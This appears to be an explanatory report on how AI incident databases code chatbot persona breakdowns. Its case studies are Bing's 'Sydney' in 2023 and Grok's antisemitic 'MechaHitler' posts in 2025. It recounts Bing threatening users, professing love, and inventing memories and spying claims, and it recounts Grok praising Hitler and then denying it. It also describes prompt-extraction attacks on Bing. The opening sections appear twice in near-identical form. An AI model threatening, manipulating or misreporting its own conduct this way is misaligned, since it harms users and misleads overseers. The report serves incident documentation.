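# Persona breakdown and erratic chatbot behaviour as a category of AI incident

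## Chatbot personas and the fields of an incident record

Persona breakdown is a candidate category of AI incident in which a chatbot stops presenting its intended persona (the name, tone, stated attitudes and way of treating the user that its makers gave it) and presents a markedly different or disordered one. The best-known examples are the "Sydney" character of Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023 and the "MechaHitler" posts by xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025.

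Such episodes end up in incident trackers, public databases that collect and classify reports of AI failures and harms. Suppose a chatbot declares love for one user and threatens another. An editor working from screenshots and a few news stories could label the threat as toxic content. The declaration of love is harder to classify because it may not be abusive, though it might make a lonely user dependent on the chatbot. Another editor might label neither message and record only that the system failed to perform reliably. All of these choices are defensible, but they affect which other incidents a researcher will later find grouped with this one. To choose well, an editor needs to know something about where a chatbot's character comes from and what each field in a record is for.

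### How a chatbot gets its persona

Developers first train a large language model to predict how a very large number of documents continue. This stage is called pre-training, and predicting well requires some representation of the people in the documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each character knows and wants. The model produced by pre-training, called a base model, can continue text in the voice of a great many characters, including real people, fictional ones and the robots of science fiction.

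Developers get an assistant from a base model by laying out the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model write the Assistant's turns. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters to bring those turns closer to what the developer wants. *The Assistant Axis* lists the usual methods as fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification.

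## Chatbot personas and the fields of an incident record

Persona breakdown is a candidate category of AI incident in which a chatbot stops presenting the persona its makers gave it (a name, a tone, stated attitudes, a way of treating the user) and presents a markedly different or disordered one. The best-known examples are the "Sydney" character of Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023 and the "MechaHitler" posts of xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025.

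Incident trackers are public databases that collect and classify reports of AI failures and harms, including erratic chatbot behaviour. Suppose a chatbot declares love for one user and threatens another. An editor has screenshots, a few news stories and a list of labels. The threat could be labelled as toxic content. The declaration of love is harder to classify, since it may not be abusive but might draw a lonely user into dependence. Another editor might ignore the content of both messages and record only that the system was unreliable. Each choice is defensible, but the label affects which other incidents a researcher will later find grouped with this one. To choose well, an editor needs some knowledge of where a chatbot's character comes from and what each field in a record is for.

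### How a chatbot gets its persona

Developers first train a large language model to predict how a very large number of documents continue, a stage called pre-training. Good prediction requires some representation of the people in those documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. The model that pre-training produces, called a base model, can portray a great many characters, including real people, fictional ones and the robots of science fiction.

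Developers turn a base model into an assistant by formatting text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model write the Assistant's turns. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters to bring those turns closer to what the developer wants. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), this usually involves fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification. Developers call the part of post-training that shapes personality "character training". Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open implementation and used it to train 11 example personas into three publicly available models. Some of the personas were humorous or deeply caring, and one was malevolent.

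According to Marks and colleagues, post-training favours and refines one character from the model's repertoire, and the model continues to produce a character afterwards. They credit the idea to earlier writers and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary, distinguishes the persona from the AI system that produces it. A coder can use this distinction without settling how much the account explains. An editor who has recorded only the character's name has not yet identified the system.

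The operator, the company that deploys the chatbot, makes the last adjustment by writing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages. The operator may or may not be the developer. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants its Claude models to have, distinguishes Anthropic from the operators who build products on its models and from the end users.

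*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) has a compact notation for how these influences combine. It writes the model's responses as a probability distribution

π_θ(y | x, c),

where y is the reply, x the user's question, c the system prompt and θ the model's parameters. A persona that hardly shows under the default prompt may show strongly once c requests it, so post-training leaves other characters within reach. The notation also gives a coder a list of places to look. The developer may have changed θ by retraining, the operator may have rewritten c, or the user may have asked or pressed for a different character through x. A screenshot normally shows y and some of x. The system prompt and the training history stay out of sight unless somebody publishes them.

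It is less clear how much change amounts to a different persona, partly because researchers use the word loosely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes this and defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, because their values stay the same and the situation explains the difference in style. By that definition, a chatbot that turns chatty when the user does has not broken down. Calling a persona "intended" also requires evidence. Anthropic's constitution provides some for Claude, though it says the model's behaviour might not always match it. If a chatbot's operator has published no such document, an editor has to infer the intended character from other evidence.

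### The trackers and who codes them

**AI Incident Database (AIID).** Human editors at the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative build this database from news stories and other public reports, which anyone may submit. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted over 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 reports. The editors do not rule on every factual claim. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, describe the entries as publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, found that more than 99 percent of the reports were English-language articles and expected newsworthy harms to be over-represented. A chatbot that professes love to a journalist is very newsworthy, so the number of such entries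 is a poor measure of how often chatbots behave this way.

**AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM).** The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs this monitor largely with software. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry supplies clusters of articles about the same event. One OpenAI model discards the clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated events. Another model writes the title, summary, harm type and severity from three of the articles. Articles can be added to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. An operator's explanation of a persona breakdown may come out a week after the screenshots,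 so it may be recorded separately from the breakdown.

The **AIAAIC Repository** (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and is now an independent public resource, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes it as manually curated from public sources, with codes for risk, harm, sector, system and governance. Because the repository covers controversies as well as incidents, an episode that caused an outcry but no clear injury is easier to include.

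The **MIT AI Incident Tracker** re-codes AIID's reports and gathers none of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the current total as 1,600 incidents, all classified by a language-model pipeline from the firm Arcola AI. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains the original design, in which one call to a model summarises the incident and assigns its risk labels. A second call rates severity from a bare list of the harms, because commentary in the news reports had skewed the model's ratings. The tool stores a short justification for each decision, which an editor can read before trusting the label.

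One small test has compared machine classification of this kind with human coding. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) reports that two reviewers coded ten incidents and agreed on consensus labels, which the team then compared with the labels from eight models. Several models matched the consensus on harm severity, risk domain and cause about as well as the two reviewers had matched each other. The result is encouraging but limited, because with only ten incidents, one changed domain label moves the score by ten percentage points. Agreement between the MIT tracker and AIID about an episode is also not independent confirmation, since both rely on the same reports.

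### Harm labels and mechanism labels

A harm label records what an event did to people, such as exposing them to toxic content, and a mechanism label records how the system came to fail. In the example of love and threats, the threatened user's fright is a harm, and a careless edit to the system prompt, if there was one, is a mechanism. Persona breakdown describes what the chatbot did, which comes after the cause and before the harm, so strictly speaking it fits neither label.

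Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, sort the existing classification schemes along this line and see no need to merge them, because a database can use several at once to answer different questions. The AI Incident Database (AIID) does this. Its *List of taxonomies* page lists three applied schemes, each the responsibility of the outside contributors who supplied it. Coverage is incomplete, however. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, 214 incidents had codes from the CSET scheme and 188 from GMF, so an editor looking for precedents will often find that nobody has applied either scheme to a comparable case.

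#### CSET: what harm occurred

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University designed its scheme around harm. Hoffmann and Frase require four elements: an entity, a harm it experienced or had a reasonable chance of experiencing, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. They separate tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which a third party usually cannot. A broken arm is tangible harm, while a child's distress at a violent video is intangible even if the child cries, because an observer sees the tears but has to infer the harm.

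The general framework has room for psychological harm. The version for AIID leaves it out and records three intangible types of special interest:

- detrimental content, such as misinformation and hate speech;
- differential treatment based on a protected characteristic;
- harm to civil liberties, civil rights, human rights or democratic norms.

Hoffmann and Frase chose these categories because they occurred fairly often in the database, interested policymakers and were comparatively easy to assess. They had reason to be cautious, because CSET's annotators disagreed more about intangible harm than about tangible harm. In one case the annotators discussed, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, which raised the question of whether anyone had been harmed or only disappointed. Still, the categories leave serious gaps for persona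 breakdown. A threat may qualify as detrimental content, but the recipient's distress has no category of its own, and an unwanted declaration of love may not fit any category.

#### GMF: how the system failed

The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) codes what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault led to the harm. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor describe coding these in sequence. The annotator first enters the goal, such as "Chatbot", which news reports nearly always reveal. The annotator then retrieves earlier incidents with the same goal and uses them, together with technical knowledge, to infer the technology. Finally, the annotator adds the technology to the search and infers the failure cause in the same way. The method is sensible where reports lack detail, but it lets a poor label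 on an early chatbot incident influence the labels of later ones.

Annotators give each label a confidence modifier and attach the passage of text that supports their choice. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines "known" as almost certain and "potential" as probable. In the first batch, which covered about 12 percent of the database, Pittaras and McGregor found that annotators had used the two modifiers about equally often. A suspected change to a chatbot's system prompt would normally be labelled "potential" at first, then "known" once the operator confirmed it.

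The most frequent "known" fault in GMF is "Generalization Failure", with 68 incidents, but annotators can add a tag to the list of causes when no existing one fits. They could therefore add one for a chatbot's loss of character without redesigning GMF, although it would name the behaviour without explaining its technical cause.

#### MIT: risk domain, entity, intent and timing

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) scheme comes from a catalogue of AI risks, most of them written about in advance of any incident. It has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page divides these into 23 subdomains, while the tracker's June 2026 update works with 24. None of the 23 mentions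 a chatbot's character, but four could plausibly take a persona breakdown:

- **1.2, exposure to toxic content:** harmful, abusive, unsafe or inappropriate material, including hate speech and profanity.
- **5.1, overreliance and unsafe use:** users who trust or humanise a system and come to depend on it emotionally or materially.
- **7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values:** behaviour that conflicts with ethical standards or with what designers or users want.
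- **7.3, lack of capability or robustness:** failure to perform reliably under varying conditions.

Sidhu and colleagues class the domain list as harm-oriented. Mylius says it describes types of risk, so he added a separate severity scale with ten categories of harm. The wording of the subdomains supports Mylius, because toxic content, which happens to a user, is listed as an alternative to lack of robustness, which is a fault in a system.

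The counts on AIID's page suggest that a doubtful case will be filed under 7.3 rather than under 7.1 or human-computer interaction. Of the 261 incidents in the system-safety domain, 253 fall under 7.3, leaving eight for the other four subdomains, including 7.1. The five largest domains account for 948 of the 988 incidents covered by the entity field. Human-computer interaction is not among them, so it can hold at most 40.

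Three further fields deal with cause. *Entity* records whether the main cause was an AI, a human or something else, *intent* whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and *timing* whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Timing does little to distinguish chatbot episodes, since 958 of the 988 incidents are coded as post-deployment. Entity and intent are more useful but harder to apply. If an operator rewrites a system prompt and the chatbot begins to abuse people, a human made the change and the AI wrote the abuse. The operator intended the edit but presumably not the result. The definitions do not specify which of these facts should determine the code, so an editor who enters "AI" and "unintentional" should explain in the text what the operator did.

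The MIT pipeline also requires a single choice within each scheme. The chatbot that declared love and made threats fits both the toxic content and robustness labels, but the model classifying the incident can enter only one in the domain field. The MIT team has suggested scoring the relevance of all seven domains instead of choosing one, which would allow the same record to include both.

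## What happened with Bing's Sydney and with Grok in July 2025

An editor needs a dependable account of an episode before applying any of these labels. The two best-known episodes left very different records. Bing Chat's strange messages appeared in private conversations, so the record consists of the screenshots, transcripts and at least one screen recording that users chose to publish. Grok posted on the social network X, where anyone could copy its replies, but its developer xAI began deleting them the same day.

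### Bing Chat, November 2022 to February 2023

The earliest known complaint came before the product's launch. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had turned rude when compared to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta warned that a report might follow, the chatbot allegedly replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft would not comment on them, but confirmed that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature, based on earlier models, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

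The complaint still has some value as evidence because, if the forum's date is right, Gupta described the behaviour almost three months before there were famous examples to imitate. The forum has since gone offline and only an archived copy of the thread remains, according to Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with no complaints of this kind. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, found that another forum user had asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely, and that the customer service representative had not understood what the thread was about. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases, so an operator's statement that nobody complained is poor evidence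 that nothing happened.

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023, according to a photo caption in WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023). Only a limited group of testers had access. Within days, several of them had extracted what appeared to be the chatbot's system prompt, and Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, lists an Ars Technica article about the leak from 10 February. One tester, a student in Germany named Marvin von Hagen, posed as an OpenAI developer and asked for "the full Sydney document". The text he received included an instruction to keep the name Sydney confidential. Willison (2023), in *Bing: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first"*, considered that the model might have invented the text, but noted that other people had obtained effectively the same text by different methods. That makes wholesale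 invention unlikely, though the copies could still omit parts of the real instructions.

The argument over the year began when a Reddit user, Curious_Evolver, asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet because it was due in December 2022. It correctly gave the date as 12 February 2023, then insisted that the year was 2022. When the user objected, Bing suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. It then called the user rude and finally offered a choice of apologising, dropping the argument or starting again "with a better attitude", along with a button for the user to admit being wrong.

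The date usually given for this exchange, 12 February, comes from Bing's reply in a conversation where Bing was wrong about the date. Willison published the exchange on 15 February, so it happened no later than that. He considered whether the screenshots were a prank but decided they were probably genuine, because they resembled other examples and the user's comment history looked ordinary. That reasoning was sensible in the first week, but resemblance is weaker evidence once a chatbot's style is well known enough for people to copy.

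Von Hagen also shared Bing's opinion of him, on 14 February according to a copy of his post in My Modern Met. At least three versions of it are in print. Bing describes him as a potential threat to its "integrity and safety" in Willison's version and to its "integrity and confidentiality" in TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. In The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, he is a threat to its "security and privacy". Bing probably answered similar questions more than once, with journalists using different answers.

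The questions differed too. In Willison's post, von Hagen asked Bing whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him, and Bing gave its best-known reply, that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. TIME reports only that he asked what Bing knew about him, and it quotes a milder answer. An entry that combined TIME's question with Willison's answer would make the threat look less prompted than it was.

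The New York Times conversation is much better documented because the paper published the transcript. Kevin Roose, the paper's technology columnist, chatted with Bing for about two hours on the night of 14 February. He told The Ringer (2023) that the transcript was about 10,000 words long, and the paper stated that it had removed only a few annotations containing links. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) writes that after about an hour Bing told him a secret, which was that its name was Sydney and it was in love with him. It told him that he did not love his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him suitable advice, then went back to asking for his love.

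In the transcript, Roose asks in his third message whether Bing's name is Sydney, and Bing asks how he knew. The column could leave the impression that the name came up later, because in it Bing declines to disclose its code name and reveals it an hour later. Roose also introduced the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality, and asked Bing to be "as unfiltered as possible". Bing answered that request with its much-quoted wish to be free and alive, which began with the words "If I have a shadow self". Roose acknowledges in the column that he pushed the chatbot, but many later summaries quote the wish without the condition.

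On 16 February Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording of Bing telling him that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. The message then disappeared, and The Register's *Microsoft's new AI BingBot berates users and lies* (2023) quotes the stock reply that replaced it, an apology for not knowing how to discuss the topic. A screenshot taken a few seconds later would have shown only the apology. Another of Lazar's posts that day described a threat to kill him, but the words TIME quotes contain no such threat, so the recordings are a better source than the captions.

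*The new Bing told our reporter it 'can feel or think things'* (2023), The Washington Post's transcript of Hamza Shaban's interview with Bing, shows the chatbot's tone changing from one message to the next. The change is most obvious after Shaban's sixteenth message, where he mentions that he is a journalist and Bing replies that it feels "betrayed and angry". In the full transcript, the grievance starts two messages earlier, when Shaban asks for Bing's opinion of Roose. Bing searched the web and complained in its answer that Roose had published a private conversation.

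Microsoft first responded on 15 February, writing in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that sessions of 15 or more questions could produce replies outside its "designed tone". Willison's version of the reply to von Hagen opens with the greeting that the leaked instructions reserve for the start of a conversation, so at least one threat probably came well before the fifteenth question. On 17 February the company limited users to five turns (a question and its reply) per session and 50 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. The limits had risen to 30 and 300 by 1 June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. For some months, then, nobody outside Microsoft could repeat a conversation as long as Roose's to see whether it would go the same way. Bing also began to give a stock refusal to questions about its feelings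 or about Sydney.

### Grok, July 2025

Grok answers X users who tag its account, @grok, in a post. On 4 July 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, said xAI had improved the chatbot "significantly". Czopek (2025), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that xAI also changed Grok's published system prompt that weekend. The new instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

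The antisemitic posts appeared on 8 July. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg had described children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas as "future fascists". Grok replied that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism, and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. A user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. When asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

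Grok also called itself "MechaHitler" that day, as USA Today's *'MechaHitler': Elon Musk AI firm scrubs chatbot Grok's antisemitic rants* (2025) reports. Czopek writes that Grok "embraced" the term, which suggests that a user may have offered it first. The two accounts are compatible, but only the post Grok was replying to would show who introduced the name.

The deletions make that post hard to find, and Czopek had to work from screenshots of posts that were no longer online. Still, screenshots of public posts are stronger evidence than screenshots from Bing, because many people could see the same post and copy it independently. Sources disagree about who deleted the posts. The AI Incident Database's *Grok Chatbot Reportedly Posts Antisemitic Statements Praising Hitler on X* names X in its description, while among the news reports listed there, The Guardian names xAI and France 24 names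 Grok. The best answer is xAI, which announced that evening that it was removing inappropriate posts and had taken action to block hate speech before Grok could post it.

On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users, and xAI released a new model, Grok 4, as planned. xAI apologised on 12 July in a statement on the @grok account. Willison (2025) quotes a part in which the company says it discovered the problem on the morning of 8 July and blames lines in Grok's instructions. If that timing is accurate, xAI was investigating for several hours before its public statement at about 7 p.m. Eastern time that day.

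The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Türkiye and Poland had also "cracked down" on Grok, for offensive comments about politicians and religious beliefs. The AI Incident Database lists this report. These comments had different targets from the antisemitic posts, and "cracked down" could mean anything from a formal complaint to a ban. An editor should establish what each government did, and about which posts, before deciding whether it belongs in the same entry. The ABC headline also mentions the resignation of X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, but the timing alone is no reason to record it as a response to the posts.

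### Why a chatbot is a poor witness to its own behaviour

At about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, a post from Grok called its earlier posts an unacceptable error and condemned Nazism. The next day, according to a CNBC report in the AI Incident Database's record, Grok denied having praised Hitler or made antisemitic comments. The screenshots contradict this denial. The 8 July post also blamed "an earlier model iteration", but Grok 4 did not replace Grok 3 until 9 July, so that explanation could be accurate only if xAI had already changed something on the afternoon of 8 July.

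A language model generates an account of its past the same way it generates any other reply, and it has no record of its conversations with other users unless a search result, a stored memory or the user's message supplies one. After the deletions, a search for the posts might have found nothing. An admission is no more reliable than a denial when the user's question already contains the accusation.

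Bing's replies had the same weakness. A Reddit user asked Bing whether it remembered their previous conversation, and it replied that it stored every conversation it had. When the user asked to see this one, Bing produced an empty box. Bing also told a journalist from The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams, but TIME noted that there was no evidence for this. When Shaban asked whether Bing had told Roose that their conversation was off the record, Bing answered as though it remembered, shortly after searching the web for information about him.

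With Grok, readers also cannot always tell whether a person or the model wrote a given post, because xAI staff evidently used the chatbot's account for company announcements. USA Today attributes the promise to remove the posts to xAI, while Czopek attributes the same words to Grok. An editor should look for confirmation from a named employee or another company account before recording such a post as the operator's statement. The entry can include what the model wrote about itself as one more output, but should not rely on it for statements of fact.

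### What to secure before coding

An editor should try to obtain the following before choosing any label, and enter "unknown" where the attempt fails.

- Full transcript: Save the complete text or a recording, with its date and source. If only screenshots exist, note who published them and whether anyone else saw the same output.
- Preceding turns: Find the first message that departs from the chatbot's usual manner, then copy the user's messages before it and any search results the chatbot used. On a social network, save the whole thread.
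- Model version: Record the model as well as the product. Outsiders had only rumours about Bing's model in February 2023, and Microsoft (2023) named GPT-4 as one of its technologies in a document dated April. Anyone who tried to reproduce Grok's posts after 9 July may have been testing Grok 4.
- System prompt: Keep a dated copy and note whether it came from the operator or from a user who extracted it. xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The lines it blamed on 12 July are not the ones that journalists had quoted from the published version, so an editor should compare the full files from before and after the change.
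- Spread across users: Count people with their own evidence and not news articles. Fortune (2023) wrote that Bing was professing adoration for its "users", but the only one it named was Roose. The AI Incident Database's 34 reports on Grok include one New York Times opinion piece twice, the second time in machine translation.
- Duration: Note the first and last known abnormal outputs, and the nearest normal ones on either side. The date of a deletion or an apology is not necessarily when the behaviour stopped. For Sydney, the answer also depends on whether Gupta's complaint belongs to the same episode.
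- Operator response: Record separately what the operator admitted, how it explained the behaviour and what it changed, using its own announcement where possible. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* described the first daily limit as 50 sessions, but Microsoft's notice set it at 50 turns, which would fill only ten sessions of five.

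## How the trackers coded these episodes

AIID has no label for a chatbot that loses its character, so it has filed each such episode under whichever existing label seemed closest. Except for one early case, the records below have codes only from the MIT scheme, all assigned by software.

The AI Incident Database has three records on Bing's strange behaviour in February 2023. *Incident 511* covers the argument over what year it was, *Incident 477* covers an "unintended persona" that appeared in long conversations such as Roose's, and *Incident 503* covers threats to users. Two more records cover other complaints about Bing. *Incident 468* is about factual errors, and *Incident 473* is about the extraction of its system prompt. *Incident 1146* covers Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025.

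Four other records are useful for comparison. *Incident 6* concerns Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because it posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets. In *Incident 845*, Google's chatbot Gemini reportedly told a student "Please die" during a conversation about ageing. *Incident 1173* covers sessions in which Gemini repeatedly called itself a failure. *Incident 1072* covers Grok's unprompted references in May 2025 to a "white genocide" in South Africa.

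| Record | Episode | Incident date | Reports | MIT subdomain | Main cause, intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Tay's tweets | 24 Mar 2016 | 28 | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | AI, unintentional |
| 468 | Bing's factual errors | 7 Feb 2023 | 5 | 3.1 False or misleading information | AI, unintentional |
| 473 | Extraction of Bing's system prompt | 8 Feb 2023 | 1 | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Human, intentional |
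| 511 | Bing's quarrel over the date | 12 Feb 2023 | 4 | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | AI, unintentional |
| 477 | Bing's "unintended persona" | 14 Feb 2023 | 6 | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | AI, unintentional |
| 503 | Bing's threats | 14 Feb 2023 | 7 | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | AI, unintentional |
| 845 | Gemini's "Please die" | 13 Nov 2024 | 2 | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | AI, unintentional |
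| 1072 | Grok's "white genocide" replies | 14 May 2025 | 22 | 3.1 False or misleading information | Human, intentional |
| 1173 | Gemini's self-deprecating loops | 23 Jun 2025 | 3 | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | AI, unintentional |
| 1146 | Grok's antisemitic posts | 8 Jul 2025 | 34 | 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | AI, unintentional |

The database's live record codes the quarrel over the date as 7.3, but a copy on its test site has 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals. Code 7.1 suggests that Bing was working against the user, while 7.3 suggests that it was malfunctioning. Both copies list the same four reports, so new evidence does not explain the difference, though a second run of the classification software might.

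Atherton and McGregor advise editors to use exported copies of the database to find patterns and the live site to confirm them. Anyone citing a code should do the same and note the date of the lookup. The code 2.2 for the extraction of Bing's prompt appears on the live site, but the cause and intent given in the table for that record come from the test site.

### Sydney in three risk domains

The three Sydney records have incident dates from 12 to 14 February 2023, and each is coded in a different risk domain: system safety, human-computer interaction, and discrimination and toxicity. The records on factual errors and prompt extraction add two more domains, so Bing's first eight days in public produced five records in five of the seven domains, all except malicious use and socioeconomic harm. Grok's posts of July 2025 attracted 34 reports, compared with 17 for the three Sydney records together,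 but count as one incident. Counting records therefore makes the Bing episode look larger than the Grok one.

The labels vary partly because the Bing episode had already been split into five records before the software classified it. All five list the same editor, Khoa Lam, so the split was presumably deliberate. Each record describes one aspect of Bing's behaviour, and the software mostly labelled that aspect.

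The label "toxic content" describes threats reasonably well, but "overreliance" is a poor fit for the "unintended persona" record, since Roose came away unsettled and published a warning rather than coming to depend on the chatbot. The record lists Microsoft, not Roose or any other user, as the harmed party, and it leaves the deployer blank although Microsoft deployed the chatbot. Its title describes the behaviour as hallucination, a term for made-up facts. Perhaps the software used that term because the description mentions that Bing would "emulate emotions", but that is a guess.

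Suppose a researcher wants precedents for a chatbot turning hostile, bizarre or self-abasing, and searches for subdomain 1.2 because the latest case involved abuse. Seven records in the table are plausible matches: Tay, the three Sydney records, the two Gemini records and Grok in July 2025. The search returns four of them:

4 ÷ 7 ≈ 57 percent.

The search returns one of the three Sydney records. Including Grok's "white genocide" replies lowers the overall share to four of eight. Adding code 7.3 to the search finds the quarrel over the date and Gemini's loops, bringing the total to six of the original seven, but about 250 other incidents also have that code. Finding the "unintended persona" record still requires a search for code 5.1.

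These seven are well-known examples, not a random sample, so 57 percent is not an estimate of how well a search for 1.2 would perform across the whole database. The search found the hate speech, the threats and "Please die", but missed the argument about a date, the declaration of love and the self-insults. A researcher who relied on it would conclude that chatbots lose their character mainly by becoming abusive.

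Other search fields also have gaps. The AIID has a page for "Bing users" as a harmed party, which lists the factual errors and the quarrel over the date. The record of Bing's threats instead names "Bing Chat users", along with von Hagen and Lazar, and the "unintended persona" record names only Microsoft. A title search for "Bing" would find all five, but the searcher would already have to know which product to look for.

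The database also suggests similar incidents by comparing texts. For the quarrel over the date, it suggests Tay, Gmail's inappropriate reply suggestions and a university's software for assessing doctoral applicants, but no other Bing record. Two of its three suggestions for "Please die" are about security robots. Editors can also link incidents by hand. They have linked Grok's two episodes but have not linked any of the three Sydney records to each other.

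*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would match each new report to an existing incident based on the report's meaning. Sydney would be an awkward test for it, because an article that covers the whole week has no single correct match. The three Sydney records list 17 reports but only 14 different documents, since one Washington Post article appears on all three and a Business Insider article on two.

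The codes for cause also separate episodes that a researcher might want to group together. The "white genocide" record is coded "Human" and "intentional", while the July record is coded "AI" and "unintentional", although xAI's explanation in each case included a change to Grok's code or instructions. This may be because the reports from May quote xAI on an "unauthorized modification" and a rogue employee, whereas many from July repeat Musk's statement that users had manipulated the chatbot. A search for failures caused by people would find the May episode but miss the July one.

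### What human annotators made of Tay

Tay is the only case in the table with codes from human annotators. Besides the MIT label, its record has codes from CSETv0, an early version of the Georgetown scheme with a field for the nature of the problem. The field offers three kinds of failure:

- **Specification:** the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really intended.
- **Robustness:** the system operated unsafely because of its environment or the inputs it received.
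- **Assurance:** people could not adequately monitor or control the system while it was running.

The annotators chose all three. The record does not include their reasons, but each choice is easy to support. Microsoft apologised for the tweets, which it said were unintended and did not represent how it had designed Tay. The data field lists input from Twitter users, which many of the reports blame. Microsoft then had to take the chatbot offline.

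This coding tells an editor more about how a character fails than "toxic content" does, and it avoids the forced choice that scattered the Sydney episode across categories. But if most cases receive all three codes, the field will group them together without doing much to distinguish them. Specification failure is close to a definition of persona breakdown, since the chatbot has by assumption departed from the intended character. Users' input plays some part in nearly every chatbot episode, and an operator that resorts to deleting posts or cutting conversations short has had trouble with control.

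The human annotators also made errors and odd choices. They rated Tay's autonomy as "medium", which the scheme defines as a system whose actions a human oversees. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that nobody could adequately monitor or control it. They also dated the incident 23 March, the day of Tay's release, while the main record has 24 March. A later version of the scheme, CSETv1, records only that a special-interest intangible harm occurred, with a note about racist and misogynist content and far-right ideology. It matches the MIT label on the harm and leaves out the failure.

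### The OECD monitor and AIAAIC

Software selected both the subject and the codes for the OECD's record *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack*. The title and summary are about Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Bing to reveal its instructions and the name Sydney. The industry is digital security, the affected stakeholder is "Business" and the only harm type is reputational.

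The monitor's explanation of why this was an incident refers to an incorrect answer and inappropriate responses, and cites misinformation and a possible loss of trust, but does not mention the extraction. The software appears to have combined two stories about Bing, taking the title from one and the justification from the other. A search for security failures would find this record, with an explanation about something else, but a search for psychological harm would not.

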